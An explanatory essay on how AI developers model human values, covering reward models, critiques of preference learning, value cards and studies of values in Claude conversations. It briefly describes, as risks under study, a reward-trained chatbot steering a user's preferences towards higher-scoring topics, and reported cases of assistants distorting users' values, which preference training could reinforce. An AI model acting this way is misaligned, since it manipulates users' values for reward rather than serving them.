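Hospitals face this problem when a neighbour says that an unconscious patient is a Jehovah's Witness. The denomination teaches its members to refuse blood transfusions, and many carry a signed card refusing them. If the doctors find a card in the patient's wallet, they have his own statement. Otherwise, they know what his religion asks of him and that most committed members would refuse. But some Witnesses accept blood, and the neighbour's report doesn't show whether he is one of them.

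## How AI developers model people's values

A company that trains a chatbot has the neighbour's problem on a much larger scale. Millions of people will ask the chatbot for advice, and its developers know almost nothing about any of them. Most developers start with paid raters' choices between two answers, which are cheap to collect.

### From comparisons to a score

A large language model first learns to predict text, which doesn't make it a good adviser. If Ana asks whether to accept a promotion that would end her Thursdays with the choir, it might just add more questions like hers. Developers commonly correct this with reinforcement learning from human feedback:

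1. The model writes two answers to the same question.
2. A rater picks the better one, usually by criteria the developers have set, such as helpfulness.
3. The developers train a second model, the reward model, to give every answer a score, so that the answers raters picked tend to score higher.
4. They adjust the first model until its answers get high scores.

Some newer methods skip the reward model but rely on the same comparisons.

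To turn choices into scores, developers assume that raters are noisily rational. If *r*(A) and *r*(B) are the scores of two answers, the probability that a rater picks A is:

*P*(A over B) = *e*^(*β* × *r*(A)) / (*e*^(*β* × *r*(A)) + *e*^(*β* × *r*(B)))

The number *β* represents how reliable the raters are. At zero they choose at random, and the higher it is, the more often they pick the answer with the higher score. Suppose answer A is a question about what Ana would miss about the choir and scores 2, while answer B is a list of the benefits of promotion and scores 1. A rater picks A about 73 per cent of the time if *β* is 1, and about 95 per cent of the time if *β* is 3. In practice developers can set *β* to 1 and look for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable, much as Ana's Thursdays gave a value for the extra shift.

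The same scores can describe very different groups of raters. If 73 out of 100 raters pick A, all 100 may lean slightly towards it, or 73 may think it clearly better while 27 find it insulting.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) cites research showing that pooling raters amounts to a voting rule called the Borda count, which gives an answer one point for each alternative that a voter ranks below it. Suppose 60 raters rank three answers A, B, C and the other 40 rank them B, C, A. Answer A gets 120 points and B gets 140, so B wins, although most raters prefer A.

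The score also omits nearly everything that makes up a conception of the good. A rater's choice doesn't reveal her reasons, just as Ana's choice of the extra shift doesn't reveal hers, and the score contains nothing about what the rater lives for. Ana is also unlikely to be one of the raters. OpenAI's researchers wrote in 2022 that their method fitted the model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their raters and themselves, rather than to "human values" more broadly.

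### The case against preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preferences are a poor substitute for values, even when we have the right person's preferences. A preference only ranks one option above another. People build these rankings from richer ideas, such as honesty, beauty or health, and we need to know which ideas they used if we want to predict what they would say about something new. If Ana prefers a gentle answer to a blunt one, we can't tell from that alone whether she would still want gentleness when it meant hiding bad news about her brother.

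A single score also implies that any two options are comparable. Suppose Ana can't say whether the promotion or the choir would be better for her. If they were equally good, another £5 a month would make the promotion better. But she probably still couldn't say which was better, even with the extra money. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call this a preferential gap, and no pair of numbers can represent it, because either one number is higher or the two are equal. Their example is someone choosing between a democracy where she risks poverty and a secure life without political freedom.

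Many systems also score each moment separately and add up the scores, which works poorly for some values. If Ana promised on Monday to visit her brother on Sunday, the visit matters partly because she promised. A score for Sunday can reflect her promise only if the developers included it in the description of Sunday.

Finally, preferences change, and a system trained to satisfy them may have an incentive to change them. Suppose a chatbot scores 9 for helping with recipes and 4 for helping with grief, and its training rewards its total score over many conversations. It could raise that total by steering Ana towards recipes.

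Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest modelling a decision in three stages. A person evaluates the options by separate standards, weighs the results against each other where she can, and then decides. In deciding about the promotion, Ana might first evaluate her options by how they affect her brother's care, her music and her pay. She might then rank his care first and leave her music and pay unranked against each other. Such a model would show her reasons and allow for comparisons she can't make.

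They propose that developers train a general assistant to meet the standards of its role, as we expect a good nurse to follow the standards of nursing, rather than simply to maximise what Ana wants according to this model. A good assistant, on their account, is unsure what Ana values and doesn't assume that she wants the same things at work and at home. It helps her understand a hard choice without pretending to know the answer. It gives her values priority over passing requests, lets them develop without manipulating them, and refuses to harm other people. Society would have to agree on the details.

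This is a sensible account of how an assistant should behave, but the assistant would still need to know what Ana values. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that it would have to learn about each user. Their ideal also isn't neutral, because they want an assistant to leave room for people's values to grow through exploration and reflection. Ruth would rather not explore alternatives to her faith, and she avoids certain books for that reason. An assistant that raised those alternatives with her, even politely, would be going against her wishes.

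### In defence of preferences

Developers have good reasons to keep collecting preferences. People can often recognise a better answer even when they can't explain why it's better, just as the teenagers in Vaisey's study could choose a moral guide from a list but couldn't state their principles. Comparing two answers also takes only a few seconds, and raters don't need to have worked out a theory of their own values first.

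Following people's preferences also leaves the final say with them. If a developer serves Ana's values instead of her preferences, somebody has to decide which of her wants express her values and which are impulses or bad habits. The experiments on Jim and his neighbours suggest that people make such decisions based partly on their own moral views. A developer who follows Ana's choices at least can't dismiss one because he thinks it unworthy of her.

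Several of the objections apply only to crude versions of the method. A developer can ask what Ana would prefer if she knew more, and can count her preferences about other people's lives as well as her own. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves accept single scores for narrow tasks, such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people are usually willing to trade quality against cost. They also note that raters mostly judge whether an answer is good *of its kind*. On this view, developers who say they are fitting a model to human preferences are already using those preferences only as data for teaching it the standards of a role.

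That is probably the best defence, but it gives up the claim that values simply are preferences. Developers would also still need some idea of what they are looking for. To find out whether Ana values honesty, for example, they would have to offer her choices between honesty and something else she wants, and they wouldn't know to do that unless they already had the concept.

### How researchers define values

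In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) examined what researchers mean when they write about aligning AI with human values. They started from four influential papers and collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cited them. They kept the 94 that had values as a central topic, and two of the five annotators read each one. The table gives their main results. Kappa measures how far the annotators agreed beyond chance.

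| What the papers do | Share of papers | Raw agreement between annotators | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither define nor describe values | 79% | 75% | 0.22 |
| Use preferences as a stand-in for values | 82% | 86% | 0.47 |
| Treat values as measurable | 90% | 89% | 0.54 |
| Use utility maximisation | 87% | 84% | 0.37 |
| Treat values as unchanging | 53% | 51% | 0.13 |

Smart and colleagues found that 91 per cent of the papers did not specify a group whose values the AI should follow, and only 29 papers gave the number of raters. They also found researchers replacing human raters with other language models because people were slow, expensive or unreliable.

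The finding about preferences is among the more reliable ones, but it is less surprising given how the papers were chosen. Three of the four starting papers have "human preferences" or "human feedback" in their titles, so work that cites them will tend to use preferences. The finding therefore describes one influential tradition better than the whole field of AI and values. The finding about definitions is less reliable, because the annotators agreed only modestly on what counted as defining or describing a value.

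An engineer can make a chatbot more polite without a theory of value. But researchers who claim that the chatbot shares human values need to define "values", because without a definition nobody can say what evidence would show the claim to be false.

### Thick models of value

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that developers and institutions record values in a more structured form, which it calls a "thick model of value". It rejects preferences for much the same reasons as before, and it also rejects plain text, such as the written principles some companies use to train their models. For example, if a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam, the instruction to be helpful could support giving her the answers, refusing so that she learns, or explaining the ideas and leaving the rest to her.

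Edelman and colleagues set three requirements for a better model:

- **It should resist distortion.** It should separate values from fads, addictions and social pressure, and separate a change of mind that the person would endorse from one that somebody else engineered.
- **It should represent shared values and norms.** Bowing is a way of showing respect in some places, and a list of individual preferences leaves out that meaning.
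- **It should apply to new situations.** For this it has to include the reasons behind a value.

They describe four ways to provide the structure. Developers can restrict what counts as a value, for example by leaving out anything a person wants only as a means. They can require that a value come from a situation someone has dealt with or a reason people actually accept. They can test whether a consideration, such as honesty, stays useful across many people and circumstances. Or they can require each new value to improve on an older one, perhaps by correcting an oversight or showing how to balance two conflicting values.

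Both approaches seem to give the right results for Ana. The first would keep the choir and drop the lottery tickets if she buys them only for the money. The second would keep "being some use to somebody" because she refused the job at the private clinic.

Edelman and colleagues are too generous when they compare such rules to a grammar, which limits how we can speak but not what we can say. Counting grass is of little use to anyone but the grass counter, so the third approach might exclude the only thing he lives for. A developer may have good reasons not to build the grass counter's enthusiasm into everyone's chatbot, but a record of *his* values that left it out would be wrong.

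There is also still little evidence for thick models. Edelman and colleagues describe them as mostly theoretical, with few implementations. Their main worked example is a 2024 study by three researchers who also helped write the new proposal.

### Value cards and the moral graph

*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) follows Charles Taylor in defining values as the criteria people use in choosing that are not merely instrumental. If you are choosing a restaurant for a meal with an old friend, you want one that is open, but only wanting it to be quiet enough for a real conversation shows what you care about.

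The study recruited 500 Americans, representative by age, sex and politics. Each participant chose one of three questions that a user might ask ChatGPT. One was about a Christian girl considering an abortion, another about a parent who wants a ten-year-old to do his homework, and the third about what weapons the rioters at the US Capitol used on 6 January 2021. The study then had two parts.

In the first, a chatbot based on the language model GPT-4 interviewed the participant about what ChatGPT should consider in its answer. If she replied with a slogan, it asked what she had paid attention to when making her own choices, or what someone she admired had paid attention to. It then wrote a "value card" with a title and a short list of things to attend to. The card "Igniting Curiosity", for example, includes moments when someone's eyes light up with interest. She could ask for changes. If the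 card closely matched an existing one, she saw the existing card instead.

In the second part, participants read three stories, also written by GPT-4, each about a person who moved from one value to another. In one, someone who had relied on discipline found that curiosity worked better. Participants said whether the person had become wiser. If most agreed, the researchers drew an arrow from the first value's card to the second's for that type of situation. The resulting "moral graph" had 85 values and 100 arrows.

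Klingefjord and colleagues used PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages, to find the winning values. An arrow counts for more if it comes from a card that many other arrows point to. If some people think A is wiser than B, and others think D is wiser than A, then D gains from both judgments. The researchers hoped this would bring out expertise without anyone having to name the experts. They identified 60 conversations in which the participant mentioned having had or considered an abortion. The most common card from these conversations, "Informed Autonomy", rose in the PageRank order as more people took part, but fell slightly in a simple count of votes.

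Almost all participants (97 per cent) ended up with a card, and 89 per cent felt well represented. When the researchers showed participants their card's position between a "wiser" and a "less wise" one, 89 per cent thought it was fair. Participants rated the process more highly than two comparison groups rated a method in which people write short statements and vote on them.

These results are encouraging evidence that people will accept such a process, but weaker evidence that the graph contains wisdom. GPT-4 wrote the stories to present each move as progress, and the researchers admit that a convincing story might sway people. They could have tested this by giving other participants a story in which someone gives up on curiosity and discovers discipline. If most of them had called that change wiser too, the graph's arrows would reflect GPT-4's storytelling.

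Participants were about as likely to choose cards from other questions (38.3 per cent) as cards from their own (38.2 per cent). Klingefjord and colleagues take this to show that the cards apply to new situations. But it could also mean that the cards are so general that they fit almost anything, which is the same complaint the researchers make about written principles.

They had not yet trained a model on a finished moral graph, so they couldn't say whether people would prefer the resulting chatbot. In 2025, Edelman and colleagues still listed as open questions whether the method would work with larger, more diverse populations and whether values collected this way could reliably guide an AI system.

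### Found or produced in conversation

Klingefjord and colleagues published one complete interview. The participant first wrote that the girl should do what Jesus would want, and that abortion is murder. When the chatbot asked about her own life, she recalled how frightened she had been when she thought she was pregnant at college, and said she would have had an abortion. She said she had since matured in her faith and now looked to the Bible for guidance.

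From this the chatbot produced a card called "Religious Adherence", which says that ChatGPT should help users follow their religious beliefs. She agreed, as long as the user was a Christian. She thought other religions were false, so encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist to follow theirs would violate her own faith. The chatbot replied that the card would apply only to her, which seems to conflict with the study's aim of producing one guide for a model that everybody uses. She objected again, and after more reassurance she accepted the card "only with fellow Christians", a condition that doesn't appear in the published card.

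The interview revealed her fear at college and her reliance on the Bible, which were there before anyone asked and help to explain what she now thinks. But it also produced the general principle that people should follow their own religion, whatever it is, which she rejected twice. In Rawls's terms, the chatbot replaced part of her comprehensive doctrine with something that citizens of different faiths could share. That principle may be a good basis for a public chatbot even though it doesn't describe what she believes.

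She noticed the difference, but other participants may not have, since many of the people in the Swedish park defended principles they had just rejected. The high success rate isn't reassuring either, because the chatbot was instructed to keep asking questions until it could confidently write a card. Even a person with no settled view about how to advise the girl would probably have come away with a card.

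Researchers could check whether a card's content came from the person or the chatbot by having two chatbots, with different instructions, interview the same person a month apart. If the two cards agreed and explained choices she had made before either interview, they would probably describe something she already valued. If each card instead resembled those its chatbot had written for other people, the content more likely came from the chatbot.

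### Values in everyday use

*Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025), a study from Anthropic, looked for values in hundreds of thousands of real conversations with Claude, the company's chatbot. The researchers used a language model to identify the considerations that Claude's answers expressed, and sorted them into 3,307 values. Some, such as transparency, appeared in many kinds of conversation, while others depended on the subject, such as "healthy boundaries" in relationship advice.

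These are values that the assistant expressed. If Ana complains about her brother and Claude recommends healthy boundaries, we learn something about Claude's training but nothing yet about Ana. Even her own messages are limited evidence of what she values. Someone who asks for help with a job application will seem to value professionalism, but may only want to pay the rent. Huang and colleagues found that Claude usually supported the values its users expressed, at least when those values were benign. So if Ana and Claude seem to agree, Claude may only be repeating what she said.

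AI systems can also influence people's values. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) reports on a search of 1.5 million Claude conversations for signs that the assistant might be distorting people's beliefs, values or actions. The criteria for "value judgment distortion" include giving confident moral verdicts when the assistant could have helped the user clarify her own values, and telling her what she ought to prioritise. Severe distortion of any kind appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but it was more common when people discussed their relationships and personal lives.

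The study measures a risk to people's values rather than a change in them, because a transcript can show that an assistant pressed a value on someone but not that she adopted it. To establish that she did, researchers would need to know what she valued beforehand and whether she lived differently afterwards.

It found that users tended to give higher ratings to conversations with more potential for distortion. If developers treated those ratings as a record of what people value, preference training would push the assistant to give more verdicts of the same kind.

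A developer keeping notes on Ana's values could at least record whether she or the assistant stated each one first. If she mentioned feeling guilty about missed rehearsals before the assistant brought up music, that is evidence of what she values. If the assistant told her that she needed firmer boundaries with her brother, and she replied that this made sense, the developer should record only that she accepted a suggestion.
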